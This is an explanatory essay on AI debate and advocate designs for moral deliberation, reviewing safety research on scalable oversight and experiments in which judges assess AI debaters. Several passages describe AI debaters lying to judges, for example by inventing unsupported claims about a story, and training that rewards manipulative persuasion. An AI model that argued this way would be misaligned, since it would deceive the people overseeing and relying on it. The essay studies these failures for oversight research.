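# Opposing AI advocates in moral deliberation and their resistance to manipulation

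## What AI advocate designs are and what they are meant to prevent

AI advocate designs are procedures in which AI systems argue for different answers to a question while a person decides what to conclude. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed the best-known version, debate, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Philosophers have since suggested related arrangements for moral reflection. An *advocate* is an AI system that argues for one position, whether or not it would pick that position itself. The *judge* is the person, or sometimes another AI system, who hears the advocates and gives a verdict.

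The designs respond to a worry about relying on a single adviser. Suppose a woman once promised her father that he would never have to live in a care home. His dementia is now severe, her own health is failing, and she asks an AI system whether she may break the promise. The system can produce a fluent argument for either answer in seconds, and she may have no way of telling a good argument from one that is merely persuasive. Present systems are already strong persuaders. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites a preprint in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. Simon doubts that such results will translate into large effects outside experiments, because a persuader must first get someone's attention and people who already have a view are hard to shift. These obstacles give the daughter little protection,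 because she brought the question to the system herself and has not made up her mind.

The worry is greater because one AI system talks with many people at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that a system nudging all of them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Even an adviser with good intentions and good answers may leave people worse off as moral agents. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from someone else. A man can tell his friend that it is raining, in which case she defers to him and her belief is only as reliable as he is, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. Deference in moral matters means adopting a view because an adviser recommends it, without seeing the force of its reasons.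 A person who does this may act rightly today but not know what to do when the next case differs a little. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, argue that people can confirm a machine's moral answers are right only if they already know the right answers, and that the skills needed for checking weaken with disuse. Relying on any such adviser also assumes that moral expertise exists and that engineers can build it into a machine. *Limitations of Computational Morality* holds that this assumption still needs examination.

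### Persuasion and manipulation

Advocate designs are meant to allow persuasion and prevent manipulation, so it matters a good deal how the two are distinguished. Simon describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. An adviser persuades the daughter if it points out that her promise was about her father's comfort, and that trained nurses could now keep him more comfortable than she can. She can ask whether the nurses would in fact do better, and whether her promise was really about comfort.

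Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) distinguishes it from both coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man who fails to persuade a woman with reasons, so he charms her, exaggerates the advantages of his plan, makes her feel guilty, or puts her in an emotional state in which the plan seems more fitting than it is. An adviser would manipulate the daughter if it kept describing her father weeping alone at night, with no grounds for expecting this, until she could not bear to think about the care home.

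The emotion is not what makes this manipulative. Anthropic permits Claude to appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If the father does panic in unfamiliar rooms, telling his daughter so will distress her, but it also gives her a reason to weigh.

An advocate's role is hard to reconcile with these norms, because advocates work mostly by selective emphasis, which Anthropic counts as a way of creating a false impression. Anthropic addresses this by distinguishing sincere assertions from "performative" ones, which both parties know do not express the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. This distinction seems to settle whether an advocate lies, but it does not settle whether an advocate manipulates, since a judge who knows that a speech is one-sided can still give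 in to the guilt it stirs up. The designs rely on the other advocates to protect the judge from such manipulation.

### Three ways to arrange the advocates

In the simplest design, the advocates don't respond to each other. Someone sets the question and lists the positions worth hearing, an AI system writes a steelman for each, people who hold those positions ideally check the result, and the reader studies every case before deciding. A *steelman* is the strongest version of a position, stated so that its best defenders would accept it as theirs. "A promise is a promise" is a weak case for keeping the father at home. A steelman would argue that he asked for the promise because he foresaw a time when he could no longer speak up for himself, that this time has come, and that a promise that lapses once it becomes hard to keep was never worth much to him. Written cases can cover five positions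 as easily as two, and they don't require a winner. Something close to this is already in everyday use. Anthropic has Claude give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though businesses building on the model can switch this off, for example to offer debate practice. The drawback of written cases is that the reader, rather than an opponent, has to catch any false statements.

A second arrangement lets the voices answer one another. It grew out of an earlier proposal by the philosophers Lara and Deckers for a single AI assistant modelled on Socrates. As Volkman and Gabriels describe it, this assistant would question the user, supply facts, clarify concepts, point out faulty logic and warn of personal limitations. It would also present the history of ethics neutrally and use it to test whether a judgement is plausible. The user would decide. Lara (2021) defends the idea in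 *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that nobody can strengthen a person's morality without taking their autonomy seriously.

Volkman and Gabriels support the aim but reject the neutrality, because the real Socrates had a point of view: "He was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian." They would build a set of AI interlocutors, each trained in a particular wisdom tradition, so that a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius could argue with the user and potentially with each other. Rival interlocutors could also come from the same tradition. The user stays in charge as co-author and editor of a growing transcript. They model the design on human inquiry, in which individual scientists favour their own hypotheses and a diverse community exposes the bias. The discussion doesn't have to reach a verdict. It succeeds if the user becomes better at taking part in moral conversation,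 which is similar to how a teacher would assess a philosophy student. They accept that this approach makes moral improvement harder and may leave the user puzzled.

Volkman and Gabriels discuss manipulation only briefly. They grant that books can manipulate readers too, but argue that reading lots of books is generally a safe way to improve oneself. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the interactivity they count as their system's great advantage would also let it adjust each sentence to the user's last reaction, which a book cannot do. Landes and colleagues prefer a single Socratic assistant because it asks questions instead of giving answers. They also accept that a flat assertion can prompt people to think for themselves, provided they engage with it critically. On that view, an advocate with a definite position does not threaten independent thought so long as the listener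 does not treat it as an authority, and hearing a second advocate contradict the first should help prevent that.

The third arrangement is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. One advocate tells the daughter that she may break her promise, and the other tells her that she may not. Each attacks what the other has said, and then she decides. To see what the opponent contributes, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In a consultancy, the daughter might hear only the case for the care home and would have to think of the objections herself.

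### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the contest as a game:

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
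5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The game is zero-sum, so neither agent can gain by going easy on its opponent. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as programs for chess and Go have done. In the 2018 proposal, the system can give its answer without a debate once training is over. In moral deliberation, however, the person wants to hear the arguments themselves.

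The debate design depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with whatever the opponent brings up, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats whether it holds as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

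"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the design with two AI agents, Alice and Bob, debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. She may not switch to Hawaii, since changing her answer concedes that Bali beat Alaska. The judge needs to see only this single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, provided both agents are strong enough to have picked the most important one.

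An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows how far this could reach. Replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, *H* can settle only easy questions. If Alice may hand it a piece of evidence *x*, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then reply with *y*, Alice can force a win on question *q* exactly when

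∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some statement *x* keeps the judge on her side whatever Bob replies. Every further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many rounds and perfect play, *H* can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes gives a feel for this. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, one of the halves must be false as well. Bob says which, Alice has to split that half in turn, and the dispute shrinks to a single number that the judge can test.

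The theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later relaxed the first assumption with protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of simulation steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many. The second assumption is the troubling one for moral questions, because a manipulator exploits the judge's mistakes.

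The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used images rather than language. Two programs disputed which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could see nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. The liar had to name one false digit at the start, and when Irving and colleagues dropped that rule, the honest side won on only 74.4%. It therefore seems worth making advocates commit to a position early. The rest of the experiment is harder to apply to the daughter's question, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and her question contains few facts that she can check so directly.

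In the original game, agents choose their own answers and may agree. The original paper counts this as a safeguard, because the rules then don't reward any agent simply for fooling the judge. Assigning one advocate to each side gives up that safeguard to ensure that the judge hears both.

The authors were cautious about using debate for value questions. They wrote that it is easy to believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they wondered whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They expected skilled debaters to learn to influence belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They also conceded that training a superhuman AI to be as convincing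 as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Rewarding both agents for honesty would not solve this, because the trainers have no independent definition of honesty to apply and two agents with a common reward could settle on compatible lies. They kept the agents in competition and asked for experiments on moral questions in which the judge starts out biased.

### Why study the judge first

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, took up that request. They define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, once reflection has suitably corrected those choices and allowing for differences between groups. What the daughter says after a sleepless night may not express her values in this sense, and she would come closer if she had full knowledge of dementia care, unlimited time to think and a warning about her own biases. Philosophers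 call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell use the idea cautiously, because real moral judgement is a messy mixture of reasoning, intuition and emotion, and they expect people to keep disagreeing even at that point. In such cases, they want an AI system to choose something reasonable on either view or return the question to people for more deliberation.

Debate is one way to approximate such reflection. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of someone choosing a bicycle. One agent recommends a road bike because it is easier to ride on the local hills. If hills matter more to this buyer than anything else, the other agent has no true counterargument left and should concede, and the debate has found the buyer's own decisive reason. But using the judge's own considered view as the standard creates a problem, because an advocate who shapes how the daughter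 reflects also shapes the view by which she will later assess the advice.

This is why the quality of the judge matters so much. Advocates have an incentive to point out a judge's bias if the judge is willing to adjust, but to confirm it if the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier, which may improve on judges above some threshold of ability and make things worse below it. They call the threshold an intuition and say that nobody knows which side of it people fall on.

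*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed testing debate with human debaters as well as human judges. One reason was that AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, which is no longer true. Another, which still holds, was that people will remain the judges even as training methods change. The paper also proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, because otherwise no one can tell whether the debate succeeded. In one informal trial, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. The next time, the judge could ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also let judges interact with the debaters between turns.

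Moral questions rarely have known correct answers to test debate against, but Irving and Askell suggested a partial substitute, which is to test whether debate reduces a particular bias. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés under White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name alone significantly changed the chance of a response. Most people agree that the name should make no difference, so an experimenter could check whether a few rounds of debate shrink its effect, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved the job.

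It is hard to predict whether a contest between advocates will protect the judge, because the advocates are rewarded only for winning the verdict, and that incentive can lead to good or bad outcomes. If exposing bad arguments wins verdicts, two equally skilled advocates should neutralise each other's tricks and leave the daughter to compare their reasons. If a confident tone or a harrowing story wins, training will favour those, and she will hear two polished performances instead of the one a single adviser would have given. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts conflicting results on questions with known answers, and such questions leave out the guilt and loyalty that come with a promise to a parent. Designers of any procedure built on opposing advocates have to establish, for the questions and judges it will serve, whether opposition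 cancels a persuasive advantage or selects for the most compelling rhetoric.

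## Deciding which parts of a moral question a debate can help with

Whether opposing advocates help a judge depends partly on what they are arguing about. The daughter's question involves facts about care homes, what her promise meant, whether her views about promises are consistent, and how much she cares about loyalty compared with her own health. An opponent who exposes errors helps much more with some of these than with others.

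The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when nothing could satisfy all of their desires. Either way, it counts as a disagreement only if at least one of them wants to settle the difference. A union and a company negotiating over wages usually disagree in both ways. They may dispute how far living costs have risen, but they also want different things. Stevenson thought that nearly all moral disputes are mixed like this, and that the clash of attitudes makes them moral. When choosing what to debate, it helps to add two more categories, disagreements about what words mean and disagreements about whether people's views are consistent.

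### One question in four parts

Suppose a future society can create digital minds (minds that run on computers), but has only enough computing power to create either ten billion with modest lives or ten million with excellent lives. A different AI advocate argues for each option. For simplicity, assume a modest life is worth 1 to the mind living it and an excellent life is worth 100, where a life below 0 is not worth living.

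Some of the claims in this dispute are factual, such as whether these minds would feel anything, whether an excellent life takes a thousand times as much computing power as a modest one, and whether competition for resources would push the modest lives below zero. An advocate is right about such a claim if the world is as the advocate describes it. Settling the facts sometimes settles the moral dispute too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about its effects.

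However, a claim can be factual and still leave the judge with nothing to check. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. Debate can't help that judge learn how the coin landed. Whether a digital mind feels anything is an even harder case, because the advocates may not know either. It would be more useful for them to debate what the society should do if the mind does have feelings, and what it should do if it doesn't.

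Other claims are conceptual. Does running a thousand identical copies of a mind side by side create a thousand lives or one? Does a "modest" life contain mild pleasures and no pain, or great joys that barely outweigh great suffering? If the advocates have different lives in mind, part of their disagreement is only apparent. An advocate is right on a conceptual point if it identifies an ambiguity the judge overlooked, or catches its opponent using a word in one sense in the premises and another in the conclusion. But no fact makes one definition of "modest" correct, and advocates can use definitions to influence attitudes, which Stevenson called persuasive definition. For example, an advocate who defines a "real life" as one of lasting achievement has dismissed modest lives without giving a reason.

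Consistency claims concern whether the judge can hold all her views at once. The advocate for the large population might ask her to compare three worlds:

| World | Who lives in it | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 million minds at 100 | 1 billion | 100 |
| Mixed | The same 10 million at 100, plus 9.99 billion at 0.5 | About 6 billion | About 0.6 |
| Large | 10 billion minds at 1 | 10 billion | 1 |

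The mixed world seems at least as good as the small one, since it adds lives worth living and takes nothing from anyone. The large world seems better than the mixed one, because it has the same number of minds, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If both judgments are right, the large world is better than the small one. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a version of this argument famous in the 1980s, and many people find each step plausible but the conclusion unacceptable.

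The advocate's consistency claim is correct if the judge would contradict herself by accepting the steps and rejecting the conclusion, and she can check this line by line. But she doesn't have to choose the large population even if the claim is correct. She could instead decide that adding billions of barely worthwhile lives makes a world worse, or that one world can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

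Two sides have a basic value conflict when they disagree about what matters even though they agree on everything else. For example, one person may want as much wellbeing as possible to exist, while another wants whoever exists to flourish and would not give that up for any number of modestly good lives. Stevenson's everyday example was a boy who agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but still wants to play. An advocate can be right about which value is at stake, but whether it can be right about which value should take priority depends on what moral truth is, if there is any.

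Organisers can sort a real dispute into these parts by listing the claims each side relies on and asking whether conceding each one would change anyone's verdict. According to Oxford University Press's summary of an essay by Stevenson, people's attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant. If the supporter of the small population would reject modest lives even if they were guaranteed never to fall below zero, there is little point in debating the guarantee.

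The sorting will be imperfect. Irving and Askell warn that values are entangled with many facts, and Stevenson pointed out that attitudes affect beliefs, as when people who want one more beer persuade themselves that the pub is still open. Similarly, a judge who doesn't want to share computing power may find it easy to believe that digital minds feel nothing.

### The analogy with Go

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) explains how debate could help a judge who cannot examine every argument. He used to think the method was impractical because debates between people are not very good at reaching the truth. He changed his mind partly because of a comparison with Go, a board game with simple rules and an enormous number of possible games.

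Nobody can play out every continuation from a Go position to see who wins. But if two very strong players play one game from that position, the result is good evidence about the games they did not play, because the loser would have chosen a better line if there had been one. In the same way, a single line of debate could be evidence about all the arguments that nobody had time to make. For this to work, the judge has to rule that an advocate who loses the line actually argued loses the whole debate.

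Human debaters miss too many replies for such a strict rule to be fair. Ngo suggests imagining that each side could consult a large team of experts before every statement. Opponents would then catch most small errors, and an error that got past a side's own experts would probably be a lie. An honest advocate could still lose through an unlucky slip, so Ngo would run the same debate many times.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, thought the comparison showed why debate would not work for moral questions. In Go, everyone knows the rules and how to score the board, so a program only has to help with the search. For moral argument to be similar, people would have to know the rules of good argument and recognise good arguments when they saw them. But a search for winning arguments will also find ones that win by exploiting people's weaknesses.

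Steiner objected to the obvious response of repairing the judge first, perhaps with computer assistance, because that means making her judge the way she would want to judge, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. The repair would already have solved it, and debate would be merely "a fancy search for high-approval actions." Steiner also pointed out that no Go stone can rearrange the board so that the opponent cannot win. An advocate's vivid account of one digital mind pleading for its life might do something like that to a judge who had been calmly comparing numbers.

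Neither of the two people who replied to Steiner defended using debate for moral questions. Rafael Harth asked whether AI systems could train on debates about physics and mathematics, eventually to find a provably secure way to align AI. Steiner answered that defining "alignment" is itself a moral question. Debate might help people check whether a system met an agreed definition, but that would still depend on how bad people are at judging arguments. Ngo was more interested in using debate to assess training methods and approaches to AI research.

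Another commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained why searching harder makes the problem worse. He was discussing a single AI system that produces sentences for people to rate, but the reasoning also applies to an advocate. Suppose that the judge's rating *U* of an argument is its true quality *V* plus an error *D*. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an argument with rating *u* is

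E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*D*)).

When quality and error have equal variance, an argument rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. When error has ten times the variance of quality, an argument rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1, and the other 10 points are expected to be error.

Yudkowsky's main concern was that real errors are worse than this, because they cluster in unfamiliar places. Counting the word "omelet" was a reasonable way to find recipes online until spammers filled their pages with it. Similarly, people may be fairly good at judging arguments made by other people but very bad at judging those found by a powerful search. Ngo agreed and said this was one reason he valued debate, which might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually and hoped it would first help researchers find something better,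 though he had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

Steiner's objection seems stronger for some parts of a moral question than for others. The argument about the three worlds fits the comparison with Go well, because the judge knows what a contradiction is and only needs help finding one. A commenter called William_S observed that a proof can become more complex without its individual steps becoming harder to check.

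Debate suits factual claims when evidence can correct the judge. Ngo says that people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they also began testing predictions, and he suggests letting debaters make predictions too. For example, the advocates could predict how much computing power an excellent life requires, and the society could test the predictions by building a few such minds. Neither a proof nor a tested prediction can settle a basic value conflict, so the debate can be scored only by the judge's own reaction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes, among other things, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, but it isn't clear what a correct answer to a basic value conflict would be.

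### What "the better reasons" could mean

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If so, there is a true answer about which population is better, and the better reasons are the considerations that make it true, even if they don't persuade the judge. A debate could help her discover the answer. According to *Moral Disagreement*, realists attribute many moral disputes to missing evidence, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination or too little systematic reflection, and a good opponent could help with each of these. If the realists are right about the causes, judges who have heard good debates should tend to agree more. But this agreement would be only weak evidence that they had found the truth, because judges who share a weakness will also agree when an advocate exploits it.

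Other philosophers connect moral truth to what people would accept after ideal reflection, or in reflective equilibrium. On this view, the better reasons are those that would still persuade the judge at the end of that process. A debate could bring her closer to that end point, but nobody can observe the end point to check whether she is getting closer.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes reflection ideal. Many think that emotion distorts it, while others think that emotions help people see what matters, so they may disagree about whether the judge should set aside her pity for the pleading mind. The order of the arguments could also matter. If she would favour whichever population she heard defended first, however long she reflected, ideal reflection would not give her a single answer.

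Two judges might also reflect perfectly and still disagree. *Moral Disagreement* calls a dispute "radical" if it would survive ideal conditions, and philosophers disagree about how many such disputes exist. John Doris and colleagues suggest one possible example, which is that people in the American South are more accepting of harsh responses to insults. They tentatively argue that neither ignorance of the facts nor any obvious bias explains the difference, but critics reply that more systematic reflection might remove it. If the dispute over digital minds is radical, a debate could help each judge work out what she would conclude on reflection, but it could not bring them all to the same conclusion.

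If there is no moral truth, neither population is the correct choice. Stevenson thought that moral statements express attitudes, as "Hooray!" does, whether or not they also describe something. A debate could still correct the false beliefs behind an attitude and show the judge that two of her aims conflict. "The better reasons" would then have to mean something like reasons that rest on true beliefs and that, by her own standards, she would want to be moved by.

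Stevenson concluded that some moral disputes have no rational resolution and only non-rational methods could end them, if anything could. This is a problem for a procedure meant to allow persuasion and exclude manipulation, since the final step in such a dispute could not be persuasion by reasons. However, he did not think a clash of attitudes has to produce a winner. People may exchange aims and influence each other in ways both sides find beneficial, which suits an open conversation better than a contest. They could also compromise, for instance by dividing the computing power between the two populations.

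All of these views treat false beliefs, confused terms and contradictions as faults, so a debate that removes them is worth having whichever view is correct. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) proposes a standard for moral reasoning that also avoids choosing between the views. It assesses how well an AI system can defend its verdict, because contested questions have no known answers to check a debate against.

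In one procedure, a second AI system identifies the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asks the critical questions for that type. AI judges then score whether the claims in the defence are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. Across nine models and 200 dilemmas, defences that failed mostly did so because their claims were not sufficient. A case based on total wellbeing and a case based on individual rights could both score highly. This standard could therefore help a judge discard a weak case, but she would still have to decide between two well-defended ones.

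### Criteria of success without an answer key

Experimenters cannot mark a verdict on a basic value conflict as right or wrong, but they can observe when it changes. If the better reasons determined the verdict, it should change when the reasons change and otherwise stay the same. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. It describes its conditions as a floor, meaning that a system must meet them before it can follow any moral view. The same reasoning applies to a person who has just judged a debate.

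The verdict should not depend on irrelevant details, such as whether an advocate says "ten billion" or "ten thousand million", or which advocate speaks first. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) finds this requirement in all the main ethical traditions. Duty-based ethics requires principles that apply to everyone alike, consequentialism requires stable preferences, and virtue ethics requires a consistent character.

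Neither people nor AI systems reliably keep irrelevant influences out of their moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the smell of cinnamon rolls affected people's moral judgements. It also reports that irrelevant emotional pictures and stories could shift language models' judgements by more than 30%, even in unambiguous cases. Libert and colleagues found that rewording a scenario could change how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points.

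Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. When they added irrelevant material to 1,000 cases, all eight models they tested still identified substantially the same moral features. This is compatible with the result from Libert and colleagues, who examined the models' choices, because a model could identify the same features every time and still weigh them differently. A judge could do the same, which is a reason to check her verdict as well as the considerations she lists.

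Deciding which changes to a case are irrelevant can itself be a moral question. The UAB Reporter (2026), describing work by the philosopher Joshua May and others, notes that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday, whereas planning a surprise party can justify lying to one's spouse. It is much less obvious whether it matters that some digital minds are copies of others. The safest changes to test are those that both advocates agreed before the debate were irrelevant.

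Invariance is not enough, because a judge who always chose the small population would satisfy it. Her verdict should also respond to relevant changes. Libert and colleagues propose that when one morally relevant quantity increases while everything else stays the same, the verdict may stay the same or switch once, but should not switch back. Suppose the modest lives gradually improve from 1 towards 100. The judge may switch to the large population at any point, or never. If she prefers the large population when the lives are worth 5, the small one at 20 and the large one again at 50, something other than the quality of the lives is probably influencing her.

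Libert and colleagues also require a system to avoid any option when a permitted alternative is better for every stakeholder. That condition is harder to apply here, because the advocates will disagree about whether minds that never come to exist are stakeholders. A simpler test of whether the judge is responding to the arguments is to refute an advocate's central premise. If her confidence in that side stays the same, she was probably relying on something other than that premise.

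The verdict should also be stable over time. If the judge chose the small population because a speech upset her, she may well change her mind once she calms down, without learning anything new. Changing her mind for a reason is different. Henselmans and colleagues treat revising a position in light of a new consideration as a legitimate part of moral argument, and cite the argumentation theorists Walton and Krabbe, who thought that discussion is pointless with someone who never commits to a view or never gives one up. A judge who changes her verdict a month later should therefore be able to say what changed it. A stable verdict proves little on its own, though, because successful indoctrination also lasts.

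Finally, the judge should be able to restate both sides in terms that their defenders would accept. If she chose the small population, she should be able to explain the opposing case that each modest life would be good for the mind living it, and that creating these minds need not harm anyone. If she can only repeat the winning advocate's conclusion, she has probably deferred to it, and if she can explain only the winning case, she has not compared the two. Restating both accurately shows that she understood them, though she may still have decided because one advocate sounded kinder.

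A judge could meet all of these criteria and still reach a terrible verdict. A judge who gives no weight to digital minds, even if they suffer, could apply that view consistently, respond to everything she considers relevant, keep the same opinion for years and describe the opposing case perfectly. A moral realist would say she is mistaken, but we could not tell this from the criteria.

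## What debate experiments show and how far they carry over to moral questions

Nearly all debate experiments have used *known-answer questions*, so that experimenters can count how often judges are right after hearing one adviser, two advocates or no one. These counts are the best available evidence for choosing between one adviser and two advocates, but they come from questions very unlike the daughter's.

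Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The correct answer is that it wants to bring them unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. An advocate for the wrong answer argued that the "masters" were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters usually want their captives in good condition. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who hasn't read it can't know that.

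### Short debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions about stories. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any accompanying material.

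On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% of the time when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help, as accuracy was then 71.7%. Workers were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, whether or not it was right. Ten extra words raised the chance of choosing an answer by about 1.2 percentage points.

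Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments in their earlier study might have failed to help judges because the writers had never replied to each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they paid ten writers to write counter-arguments to the existing arguments and kept the 16 best judges from a pilot, who had up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant. Judges who read the arguments were also more often confidently wrong, although this stopped when the experimenters gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

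### Hiding the story from the judge

Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University got a different result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judges could not see the story. The 19 participants, most of them from the university's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short extracts, and the software highlighted those that really came from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more. In the consultancies, a single debater defended the wrong answer half the time.

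Judges were right after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, and judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding new evidence and at lying. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

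Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, showed that AI debaters could help too if they argued better. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the version most likely to convince a judge. The human judges were 21 people who had passed a training phase. The results from the experiments with hidden stories look like this:

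| Experiment | Advocates | Judges | Right with no help | Right after one adviser | Right after two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

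The 88% is close to the 89% that people score on the hard QuALITY questions when they can read the story, but such readers would probably score higher on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. On these questions, more persuasive consultants, who argued unopposed, made AI judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made the same judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

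Michael and colleagues pointed out three differences that could explain why their debates worked when earlier ones had failed: the debates could go on until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and she could not skim the story. Later results make the first two explanations less likely. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript, and AI judges gained nothing from extra rounds. The best remaining explanation is that the story was hidden from the judge, because a judge who knows nothing about the story can learn a lot from a few true quotations, whoever supplies them.

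### Questions with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this by including questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. They used nine sets of 128 questions each. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge. All the judges were AI systems, usually weaker than the debaters.

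Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also passed the harder test of beating the judge's unaided answers when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, though giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate had a small advantage or none.

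A consultant who is wrong half the time is also a poor stand-in for the adviser the daughter would really consult, which would normally recommend the answer it thought best. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer, and found that judges were equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, judges did slightly worse than with the consultant if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong.

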